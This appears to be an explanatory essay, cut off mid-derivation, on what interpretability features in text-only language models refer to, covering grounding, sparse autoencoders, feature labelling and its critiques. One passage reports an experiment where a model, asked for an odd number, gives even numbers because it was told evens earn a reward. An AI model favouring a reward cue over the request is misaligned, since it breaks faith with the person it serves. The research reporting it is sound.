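# What interpretability features in text-only language models refer to

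## What a feature is and what it could refer to

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Interpretability research studies what happens inside the network between the input and the prediction. Much of this work involves finding patterns in the network's internal activity, called *features*, and giving them names such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "deception" or "honesty". These are ordinary words for things in the world, but some of the models have received only text, so it is unclear whether a feature labeled "honesty" has anything to do with honesty or only with how people write about it.

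### From text to features

Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe how training shapes these vectors. The model estimates a probability for every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable in that context. Although nobody supplies definitions, tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors because the similarity helps prediction.

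A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to make a prediction. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve. Each layer computes an update to every token's vector, based partly on the preceding tokens, and adds it to that vector. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. The activation for "bank" after "the river" therefore differs from the activation for "bank" after "a loan from the", although both started from the same token.

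In the smallest GPT-2, an activation *h* has 768 numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed vector φ, and the projection φᵀ*h* is a single number that measures how far the point lies along it. Someone who calls the direction a feature claims that this number rises and falls with something identifiable and that it affects the output. The definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires both. A feature's activation must predict the presence or expression of a concept and be causally relevant to it.

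Researchers turned to directions because single neurons are hard to interpret, since one neuron often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated to a person. A common hypothesis is that this happens because models represent more features than they have dimensions, using directions that are nearly at right angles. If all features were directions, an activation would be roughly a weighted sum of them, *h* ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ is the direction of a feature and αᵢ is its strength. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several features that are not directions, including the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2. Researchers also use the word "feature" for different kinds of object. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes four, from individual neurons to the components of larger circuits.

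Researchers use several tools to find and test features. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen property, such as whether a sentence is true, from activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active directions out of a very large set. These directions are candidate features that nobody specified in advance. *Steering* means changing a feature's strength while the model runs to see how its output changes.

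Claims about features can easily go beyond what these tools measure. Barez and colleagues explain what an interpretable neuron would be by imagining one that is strongly active whenever the token is the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue-related concepts when someone manipulates it. They write that one could conclude that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue. That conclusion moves from evidence about a word in the input and words in the output to a claim about a concept, which many readers will take to mean the colour.

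### Content, correlation and error

Part of the trouble is that the word "feature" is ambiguous. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a blog post on the philosophy of interpretability, collects passages in which the same researchers use it for two different things. In a 2020 paper, Olah and colleagues write that early layers "contain" features, meaning parts of the network, and that the network's neurons recognise "dog related features, including heads", meaning parts of dogs.

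Philosophers call the internal state that does the representing, such as a direction in activation space, the *vehicle*. They call what it represents the *content*, which could be an object, a property, a relation or a whole fact. For example, the lines on a road map are vehicles whose content is the roads. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that this distinction opens up separate lines of research. Researchers can ask which vehicles a model uses, such as neurons or directions, and early layers or late ones. They can also ask whether the contents are real entities or only the grammatical and statistical properties of words, and whether a model represents its users or itself.

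*Reference* is the relation between a word or an internal state and the thing it is about. It requires more than correlation. A single feature correlates with many things at once, such as a particular string of letters, a topic, a register, and the kind of website where such sentences tend to appear. If the feature refers, it refers to one of these rather than to all of them. Reference also brings a standard of correctness. A correlation of 0.9 only measures how often two things occur together, so the exceptions are not mistakes. But if a state represents coffee, then its activation on text that has nothing to do with coffee is an error, called *misrepresentation*.

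Suppose, as in the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), that a feature labelled "coffee" is active on the word "coffins". This is an error if the feature's content is the drink, but it is correct if the content is the letters "coff", in which case the label is wrong. The activations are identical in both cases, so activations alone cannot decide between them. Declaring the content to be "coffee or coffins" would remove the error, a move that philosophers discuss as the disjunction problem. But if every activation counted as correct in this way, saying that the feature represents something would add nothing to saying when it is active. For this reason Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a later blog post on their paper, require any account of content for neural networks to separate content from correlation and to explain how error is possible.

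### Five kinds of grounding

The worry about text-only systems is older than language models. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything apart from the interpretation people give them, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every string of characters leads only to more strings. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models face the same problem, with vectors in place of symbols. A thought experiment about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable has become the standard way to make this argument.

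"Grounding" has meant several things in this debate, and Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five.

- Referential grounding is whatever connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about, as the word "Paris" and a map of Paris both connect to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a representation to perception or movement, as when the concept of football involves the look of a pitch and the feel of a kick.
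- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, as "bachelor" connects to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to make sure they have understood each other.
- Epistemic grounding connects an expression to a store of information. In MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, that store was a set of facts and rules about infections of the blood.

They hold that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, and they argue for this by ruling out the other four kinds, including sensorimotor grounding, which was Harnad's own solution. Linking the concept of a dog to an image of a dog links one internal representation to another, but doesn't explain what makes the image an image of a dog. If the image represents a dog because it resembles one, then the connection to the world comes from the resemblance rather than the sensory format. Cojocariu (2026),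 who criticizes their wider argument in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, maintains that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved but agrees that referential grounding is the only one of the five kinds that bears on it.

Senses may still be relevant despite the elimination. They might be the only way a system can acquire referential grounding, or one of several, and that is a substantive dispute. Having referential grounding also doesn't mean that a system has a mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a system could have internal states with content and still lack understanding or consciousness.

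### Description and reference

Any feature raises two separate questions. The question of description is which account best fits what the feature responds to and what it does. The question of reference is what, if anything, makes the feature *about* the thing in that account.

Experiments can do much to answer the question of description, and they sometimes overturn the obvious answer. Lee and colleagues give the example of OthelloGPT, a small model trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. When researchers trained linear probes to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white stone, the probes were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Probes trained to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone" were right 99 per cent of the time. The model had encoded the board in terms that the researchers had not tried at first. Shared names can also mislead. Lee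 and colleagues note that one study of "gender" examined pairs of nouns such as "king" and "queen", while another examined gender bias in sentences about nurses, and the two may not have found the same thing.

More accurate probes would not settle what a feature refers to. A feature could match "my stone on this square" almost perfectly and still represent either a position on a board or a regularity in lists of moves. Deciding between them requires a theory of what gives a state its content, and the theories disagree. The content may also be hard to express in human terms. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that have no natural description in words, and Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that if a model's states have content, it may not match human concepts at all.

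### Four candidates for "honesty"

Lee and colleagues list a study that found directions for honesty and truthfulness in Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. A feature labeled "honesty" could refer to at least four things: the word, the topic, the honesty of a speaker in the text, or the honesty of the model itself. Several of these occur together in ordinary writing, so determining which one the feature refers to requires passages designed to separate them.

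A feature associated with honesty could refer to the word "honesty" or to the topic. A seed catalogue might contain the word only as the name of a garden plant. A paragraph about a clerk who admits a mistake he could have hidden is about honesty even if it never uses the word, and so is its Finnish translation. A feature that is active on the catalogue but inactive on the paragraph about the clerk tracks a string of letters. The opposite result is evidence that the feature tracks the topic.

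Comparing a swindler's speech in praise of candour with a passenger truthfully telling a stranger the time of a train can distinguish a feature for the topic of honesty from one for the speaker's honesty. The topic feature should be active on the speech and inactive on the train time, and the feature for the speaker's honesty should do the reverse. The test also needs a control for truth, because an honest statement can be false. On the usual philosophical account, which Williams and colleagues summarise, a liar asserts a falsehood that he does not believe; jokes, fiction and plain error involve falsehood without lying. If the passenger has misread the timetable, his statement is false but he is still honest. A feature that becomes less active on his statement is tracking falsehood, even if it is labelled "honesty".

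The speaker's honesty and the model's own are the hardest pair to separate. Quotation can help. When a model accurately reports what a liar told the police, the speaker in the text is dishonest but the model is not, so a feature for the speaker's honesty should fall while a feature for the model's own honesty stays level. But a chatbot's replies are also text with a speaker, the "assistant", and a feature might only track how honest that character seems. Comparing a reply that the model wrote with the same reply pasted in by a researcher does not help, because the same sequence of tokens produces the same activations. A better comparison uses two false answers in equally confident wording, so that the assistant sounds the same in both. The model answers one of the questions correctly in other contexts and always gets the other wrong. If a feature separates the two answers and also stays level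 when the model quotes other people's lies, the model's own honesty becomes a serious candidate for what the feature refers to.

Steering provides a second line of evidence. Strengthening a word feature should make "honest" appear more often, and strengthening a topic feature should produce more talk about honesty. Strengthening a feature for speakers' honesty should make characters in stories confess more often. If the feature concerns the model's own honesty, strengthening it should make the model's answers more closely match what it encodes as true, even when they don't mention honesty. This last prediction assumes that the model has internal states its answers can match or contradict. Williams and colleagues stress that it is controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs and intentions, or make assertions. Without a close functional analogue of belief, a model could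 have features for the word, the topic and the honesty of speakers, but it would have no honesty of its own for a feature to refer to.

### Which models are text-only

Many of the best-known features come from models that also accept images. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* describes image input for the whole Claude 3 family, which includes Claude 3 Sonnet, the source of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature. Google Cloud lists images among the inputs of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the addition of image input to the Gemma family, except in the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has one billion parameters and takes only text. Llama 2 also takes only text. Developers build image-handling systems on top of it by attaching a separate vision encoder and training the combination further, as *LLaVA-Gemma* (2024) explains.

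| Model | Inputs | Relevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Text | Reported features include the sentiment of film reviews |
| Pythia | Text | Reported features include the latitude and longitude of places |
| Llama 2 | Text | Reported features include honesty and truthfulness |
| Gemma 3 1B | Text | Learned by distillation from another model |
| Gemma 3 4B and larger | Text and images | Same family as Gemma 3 1B |
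| Claude 3 Sonnet | Text and images | Reported features include the Golden Gate Bridge and deception |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Text, code and images | Produces text only |

Features from the models that accept images are good evidence about description but weaker evidence about reference, since a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet may come partly from photographs of the bridge. GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 and Gemma 3 1B are cleaner cases because they accept only text. Gemma 3 1B is less certain than the others because Google DeepMind trained the Gemma 3 models by distillation, in which a model learns to match another model's predictions. If that other model had learned from images, some information from them could have passed into Gemma 3 1B, even though it never received any images itself.

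New models that are clearly text-only are also becoming rarer. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), even the small E2B and E4B models have image and audio encoders, and Anthropic lists image input for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it released in September 2026. The most direct evidence about reference in text-only models therefore comes largely from older, less capable systems.

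## Labelling a feature by what activates it and what it changes

Interpretability researchers usually label features without a theory of reference. They take a feature to mean whatever reliably activates it, together with the effect of changing its strength. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) turns this working view into conditions for a useful set of features. Researchers must be able to describe the inputs that activate each feature, and the description must hold for varied text, including text written to test it. They must also be able to describe how later layers respond when the feature's strength changes, and the two descriptions should agree. Together, the features should account for a large share of what the part of the network they come from does.

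The condition about effects can settle cases that activations leave open. Suppose that strengthening the feature labelled "coffee", which is also active on "coffins", makes "espresso" and "mug" more likely but doesn't affect "coffer". The feature's effect on the rest of the network then fits coffee but not coffins, which is some reason to call its activation on "coffins" an error. If strengthening it made every word beginning with "coff" more likely, the label would be wrong instead. Even then, as with the neuron for "blue", the evidence would concern only words.

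Bricken and colleagues leave open whether a model is in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are just a convenient description. But they think that finding similar features in different models suggests that features have some existence beyond any one model.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

In the small text-only model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so no short label fits it. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders to describe the activity of the model's 512 neurons with up to 131,072 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) later applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, using activations from halfway through the model.

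The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes an activation *h* and computes a strength αᵢ for every feature *i*:

αᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is a learned vector with as many numbers as *h*, and *e*ᵢ · *h* is large when *h* points in a similar direction. The learned offset *b*ᵢ can act as a threshold. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so a feature is either inactive or active to some positive degree.

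The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from these strengths:

*ĥ* = *c* + Σᵢ αᵢφᵢ

The reconstruction *ĥ* is the weighted sum of feature directions φᵢ introduced earlier, plus a constant learned vector *c*. Training adjusts *e*, *b*, *c* and φ to make the following loss as small as possible on average over many activations:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ‖φᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖φᵢ‖, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

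As a simplified example of the penalty's effect, suppose that λ is 5, the value Templeton and colleagues used, and that one feature's direction has length 1 and exactly matches a part of *h* that has length 10. Leaving this part out gives an error of 100, and reproducing it in full gives a penalty of 50. The total is lowest at a strength of 7.5, where the error is 6.25 and the penalty is 37.5. If the matching part had length 2, any strength above zero would add more to the penalty than it removed from the error, so the autoencoder would do best to leave that part out. The penalty therefore leads the autoencoder to describe each activation with a few strong features and drop faint detail.

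Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The features also don't cover all the information in the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

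The autoencoder's training loss does not refer to words, meanings or the model's output. People and other models add the labels afterwards. Bricken and colleagues point out that a feature's effects are a useful check, because the autoencoder did not use them to learn the feature.

### From activating passages to a tested label

To label a feature, researchers run the model over a large collection of text, record the feature's activation on every token, and pick out the passages with the strongest activations. A person or another language model then reads these passages and proposes a label. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives an example in which a language model reads three passages, about childhood memories, an appreciation of science and the rewards of a career, and proposes the label "Personal experiences or opinions".

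The next step is to test the label on new text. Bills and colleagues (2023; method described by Feldhus and Kopf) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Another language model, called the *simulator*, then received only a label and some text and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only about 1,000 neurons scored 0.8 or higher.

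Part of the trouble probably came from using neurons instead of features. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to write the labels and predict activations on text held back for the test. The predictions were significantly better for the features. But a simulation score depends on the simulator as well as the label, and Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns.

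Paulo and colleagues (2024) replaced the guesses with yes-or-no questions in two tests, *detection* and a variant called *fuzzing*. In detection, a model reads the label and a passage and decides whether the passage would activate the feature. Other researchers skip the simulator and compare the feature's average activation on passages that fit the label with its average on passages that don't.

These tests need passages that fit the label but might leave the feature inactive. Suppose a feature is active only on suspension bridges and somebody labels it "bridges". Every activating passage fits the label, so checking only those passages won't reveal that the label is too broad. The test has to include a passage about another kind of bridge, such as a stone one. Bills and colleagues observed that labels written by language models are often too broad.

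Researchers can also run such tests by hand. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python code. It was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive when "rihgt" appeared in English walking directions, so it did not represent typing errors in general. Because it was also active on division by zero and invalid inputs, they labelled it "code error".

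The last step is steering. When Templeton and colleagues greatly strengthened the code error feature on correct code, the model produced an error message for a fault that wasn't there. When they set the feature to a negative value on faulty code, the model printed the result the code would have given without the fault. Feldhus and Kopf regard such interventions as the most rigorous tests of a label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) also asked people whether a feature's effects on the output matched its description.

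### Two labels for one feature in GPT-2

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists two labels for one feature in the smallest GPT-2. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "phrases related to honesty", and GPT-4o mini wrote "instances of the word 'honest.'" These labels correspond to the topic and the word, two of the four things an "honesty" feature could refer to.

The table below tests both labels on ten invented passages. The activations are also invented, and each is the feature's highest value in the passage. "Yes" means that someone relying on the label would expect the feature to be active.

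| Passage | Invented activation | "Phrases related to honesty" | "Instances of the word 'honest'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gave an honest answer. | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| It was an honest mistake. | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| The Honest Lawyer is a pub near the station. | 7 | No | Yes |
| The password was honest-otter-42. | 6 | No | Yes |
| Honesty is the best policy. | 3 | Yes | No |
| He handed in the wallet with the cash still inside. | 0 | Yes | No |
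| The minister admitted everything to the inquiry. | 0 | Yes | No |
| Tell me the truth. | 0 | Yes | No |
| The train leaves at nine. | 0 | No | No |
| Boil the potatoes for twenty minutes. | 0 | No | No |

If any activation above zero counts as active, the topic label is right for five passages and the word label for nine. A rough simulation score, which correlates the activations with a guess of 10 for every "yes" and 0 for every "no", is 0.01 for the topic label and 0.95 for the word label. Real simulation scores use a guess for each token instead of each passage.

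Only six of the ten passages distinguish the two labels. The pub and password passages contain the word "honest" but aren't about honesty, while the passages about the wallet, the inquiry and the request for the truth are about honesty but don't contain the word. Both labels are right on the passages about the honest answer, the honest mistake, the train and the potatoes. People mostly write "honest" when they are discussing honesty, so the passages of ordinary text that activate the feature most strongly will tend to resemble those about the honest answer and the honest mistake. A labeller who sees only passages like these has little reason to prefer one label to the other.

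The word label gets only one of the ten passages wrong, "Honesty is the best policy". Changing the label to something like "the word 'honest' and closely related words" would fix this, but that change is based on the passages in this table, so a fair test would need new ones.

Neuronpedia lists the tokens that the real feature makes more likely. The highest-scoring are "honest" (1.20), "truthful" (1.01) and "honesty" (0.93). The list also includes "dishonest" and the word endings "parency" and "cipled", as in "transparency" and "principled". These suit the topic label. "Broker" (0.80) suits the word label better, since brokers have little to do with honesty except in the phrase "honest broker".

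The feature's position also favours the word label, because the autoencoder reads activations as they enter the second of GPT-2's twelve layers, when a token's vector still holds little beyond the token's identity. But this early position makes the list of promoted tokens less reliable. The usual way to compute that list is to compare the feature's direction with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens at the end, which ignores the layers in between.

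### Labels from what a direction makes the model say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presented to general readers in July, offers a way to take those layers into account. Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation in one layer alters the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones. The researchers average this over a thousand prompts:

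*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)

The result is one table of numbers per layer, which converts an activation at that layer into its average effect on the final layer. The model's own scoring step then turns that effect into a ranked list of words. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt, so the list contains words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

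In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

The researchers also tested how much of a concept such a label covers. They recorded the model's activation just before it answered the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a part built from sixteen of the lens's directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. Most of what the model encodes about a concept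 therefore lies outside the directions that control whether it names the concept.

A model can also use a property without being inclined to name it. Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with an adjective, as the passage required, but "adjective" did not appear among the lens's words. The word did appear when the model was asked which part of speech would come next. Labels based on output words would omit the property in the first case, even though the property was guiding the output.

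### Models that put activations into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses whole paragraphs as labels, which can express more than single words. The method uses two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the *reconstructor* estimates the original activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and reconstructed activations. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reduce the same kind of error, but it reconstructs the activation from a list of feature strengths rather than from text.

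The two copies could in principle develop a code that people can't read. To discourage this, the researchers first train them on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each token. After this step the reconstructions capture 30 to 40 per cent of the variance, and further training raises this to 60 to 80 per cent. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowers the figure only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructions depend on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

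The descriptions can express hypotheses that a list of features would not make obvious. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions of its activations repeatedly referred to a user whose first language was Russian, even before anything in the prompt plausibly hinted at this. The researchers found the likely cause in the training data, where someone had translated prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

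Descriptions can also be used to steer the model. The researchers edit a description, reconstruct an activation from both the original and the edited version, and add the difference to the model's activation. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, and the ending changed as intended about half the time. In another test, they asked for an odd number but told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more frequent. This is better evidence than the couplet because the edit contained none of the words the model then produced.

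The descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about details, and the researchers advise reading the descriptions for their themes. Even an accurate description leaves some room for interpretation. For example, the description "The user's first language is Russian" could help recover an activation that encodes only a style of English typical of Russian speakers.

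### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known example of a labelled feature comes from the largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Nearly all of the feature's strongest activations are on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activates weakly on similar bridges, other San Francisco landmarks and tourist attractions elsewhere.

Templeton and colleagues measured how specific the feature is by having Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activations of varying strength, from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the whole passage) to 3 (the label cleanly describes the text that activated the feature). Strong activations fitted the label closely, while weak ones fitted less well. They suggest that the weak ones may fit less well because the model uses strength to encode confidence, because the autoencoder separates features imperfectly, or because the label is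 slightly wrong. They had picked this feature and three others for looking easy to label, so the result doesn't carry over to a typical feature.

The researchers then tested the feature on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. In all six languages, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. This is strong evidence that it does not track a string of letters.

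Claude 3 Sonnet also accepts images, and the bridge feature is active on pictures of the bridge even though the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. Some features are active on almost any picture, so Templeton and colleagues excluded those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the bridge feature was the most strongly active.

Other features are also active on the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". One is active on the word "bridge" in several languages, another on phrases containing "Golden Gate", and another on the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Because the autoencoder has separate features for the word, the phrase and the kind of place, it is harder to explain the Golden Gate Bridge feature as any of these. But how finely an autoencoder divides concepts depends partly on its size. A single "San Francisco" feature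 in the smallest of the three autoencoders corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

For the steering test, Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its highest recorded activation, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Asked about the most calorific food at McDonald's, a version that Anthropic briefly offered to the public answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself". The researchers had chosen the label only from passages in which the feature was active, so its effect in unrelated conversations confirms the label. But the feature never reaches that strength in normal use. The test shows that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strengths.

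Removing features at their ordinary strengths fills part of this gap. Templeton and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features whose removal most reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" were labelled "Kobe Bryant", "California", "Capitals", "Los Angeles" and "Los Angeles Lakers". When the sentence was about his team's biggest rival instead, the "California" and "Los Angeles" features had little effect. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows labelled features contributing to an answer as their labels suggest.

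### Features as concepts

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that features like this one amount to a basic form of conceptual understanding, which they describe as connecting a thing's different appearances under a single representation. They take the idea from Wittgenstein's remark about understanding that consists in "seeing connections".

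The argument begins with training. A model's training text describes the Golden Gate Bridge in many ways, such as "San Francisco's most famous landmark" or an orange bridge in the Art Deco style. The text that follows one description is often relevant after another, so the model will predict better if all of them lead to the same internal state. It will also learn to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge, but only if that improves its predictions. Training therefore favours states that group inputs in ways that are useful for producing output.

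Beckmann and Queloz then set out what it takes to show that a model has such a state. The feature must activate strongly when the bridge comes up and reach its strongest activations only for this bridge, and changing the feature must change the output accordingly. The second condition rules out features for bridges or famous landmarks in general, which would also activate strongly when this bridge comes up. Beckmann and Queloz conclude from the results of Templeton and colleagues that the bridge feature meets all of these conditions and plays a role analogous to that of a human concept. They don't extend this conclusion to every feature. Some have no counterpart among human concepts, and others concern the task of writing text, such as a feature for refusing to answer.

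The evidence is uneven across the three conditions. Templeton and colleagues measured specificity and tested the effects of steering, but they had more difficulty measuring how reliably the feature responds whenever the bridge comes up. They offer the six translated sentences only as a basic check. The argument depends most on this reliability, since the feature is supposed to respond to the many ways in which the bridge can appear. Descriptions that don't name the bridge would be a harder test than encyclopedia sentences that begin with its name.

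The argument is a good reason to reject the idea that the bridge feature is only about a string of letters, but it is less clear that it shows the feature is about the bridge itself. Beckmann and Queloz describe features as tracking entities across different descriptions, so the feature would group these descriptions because they describe the same bridge. But it could instead group them because similar text follows them. In a model that accepts images, the feature also connects the descriptions to photographs of the bridge, while a similar feature in GPT-2 or Llama 2, which take only text, could connect them only to other descriptions.

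## The case that labels say more than the evidence

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is an unusually favourable case. Sceptics regard a label as the interpreter's summary of a few activations, which may not match anything the model uses. They worry that the label may describe the feature badly, as "coffee" would if the feature were active on the letters "coff". They also worry that the feature could be an artefact of the autoencoder, in which case even an accurate label wouldn't describe anything the model uses. In either case it would be too early to ask what the feature refers to.

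### Labels that fail on new text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that labeling a neuron from the passages that activate it most strongly can be misleading. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an older text-only model, and looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of a sample of neurons. The top sentences for neuron 221 differed by collection. Those from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets.

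Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Someone who had seen only one collection would have had a clear label and no reason to doubt it. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the differences mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and resemble each other, even if the direction has nothing to do with what they share.

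The same experiments also found directions with a more stable meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. In single collections, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron and word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of pairs, compared with almost none expected by chance. Some directions do track something general, but the top sentences from one collection do not reliably show what it is.

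In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with high simulation scores (at least 0.8). GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted each label, and the researchers placed these in new sentences. They also searched a large body of text for other passages that activated each neuron. On average, a neuron was active on 64 per cent of the items that fitted its label, and only 50 per cent of the items that activated it fitted the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

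The scores could be high despite these results because each came from only ten passages, five with very strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and GPT-4 labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but random text rarely contains "2001", so the score can still be perfect. Among the 300 labels, higher scores did not predict better results on the new sentences.

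Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model uses. In their example, the model reads "The year after 2023 is" while the researchers replace a neuron's activation with the one it has when the sentence contains 2000 instead of 2023. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. They ran similar tests on groups of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Neurons labelled as numerical did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant tokens. Some neurons did carry the information, but the labels were poor at identifying them.

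Some of this failure comes from labelling neurons, which are harder to describe with short labels than features are, but the flaw in the scoring applies to features too.

The wording of labels can also be ambiguous. More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". "Related food items" could mean the ingredients of a pizza or all Italian food, so two people could read the label correctly and still make different predictions. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal notation such as a programming language might be better. This would work well for "tokens that begin with S", but it is hard to see how anyone would define honesty that way.

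### Features that depend on the autoencoder

Even a label as simple as "starts with S" can have exceptions that are hard to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well autoencoder features identify the first letter of a token in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google DeepMind. One feature seemed to track tokens that start with S. It had an F1 score of 0.81, on a measure that combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. But the feature was inactive on "short", even though the model could correctly give the word's first letter. A feature for the word "short" was active instead.

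To test whether this second feature carried the spelling information, Chanin and colleagues removed it. The model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they removed any other feature. They then repeated the test after taking out the part of the feature's direction that lay along the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe. This time, removing the feature had no significant effect. They call this *absorption*, meaning that a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role and the general feature does not activate in those cases.

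The loss function given earlier explains why training favours absorption. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, φ(S) and φ(short), and the activation on the token "short" is their sum. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction can rebuild the activation exactly, at a penalty of

λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

It can also rebuild it exactly with a single merged feature whose direction is φ(S) + φ(short). The length of that direction is √2, so the penalty is

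λ√2 ≈ 1.41λ

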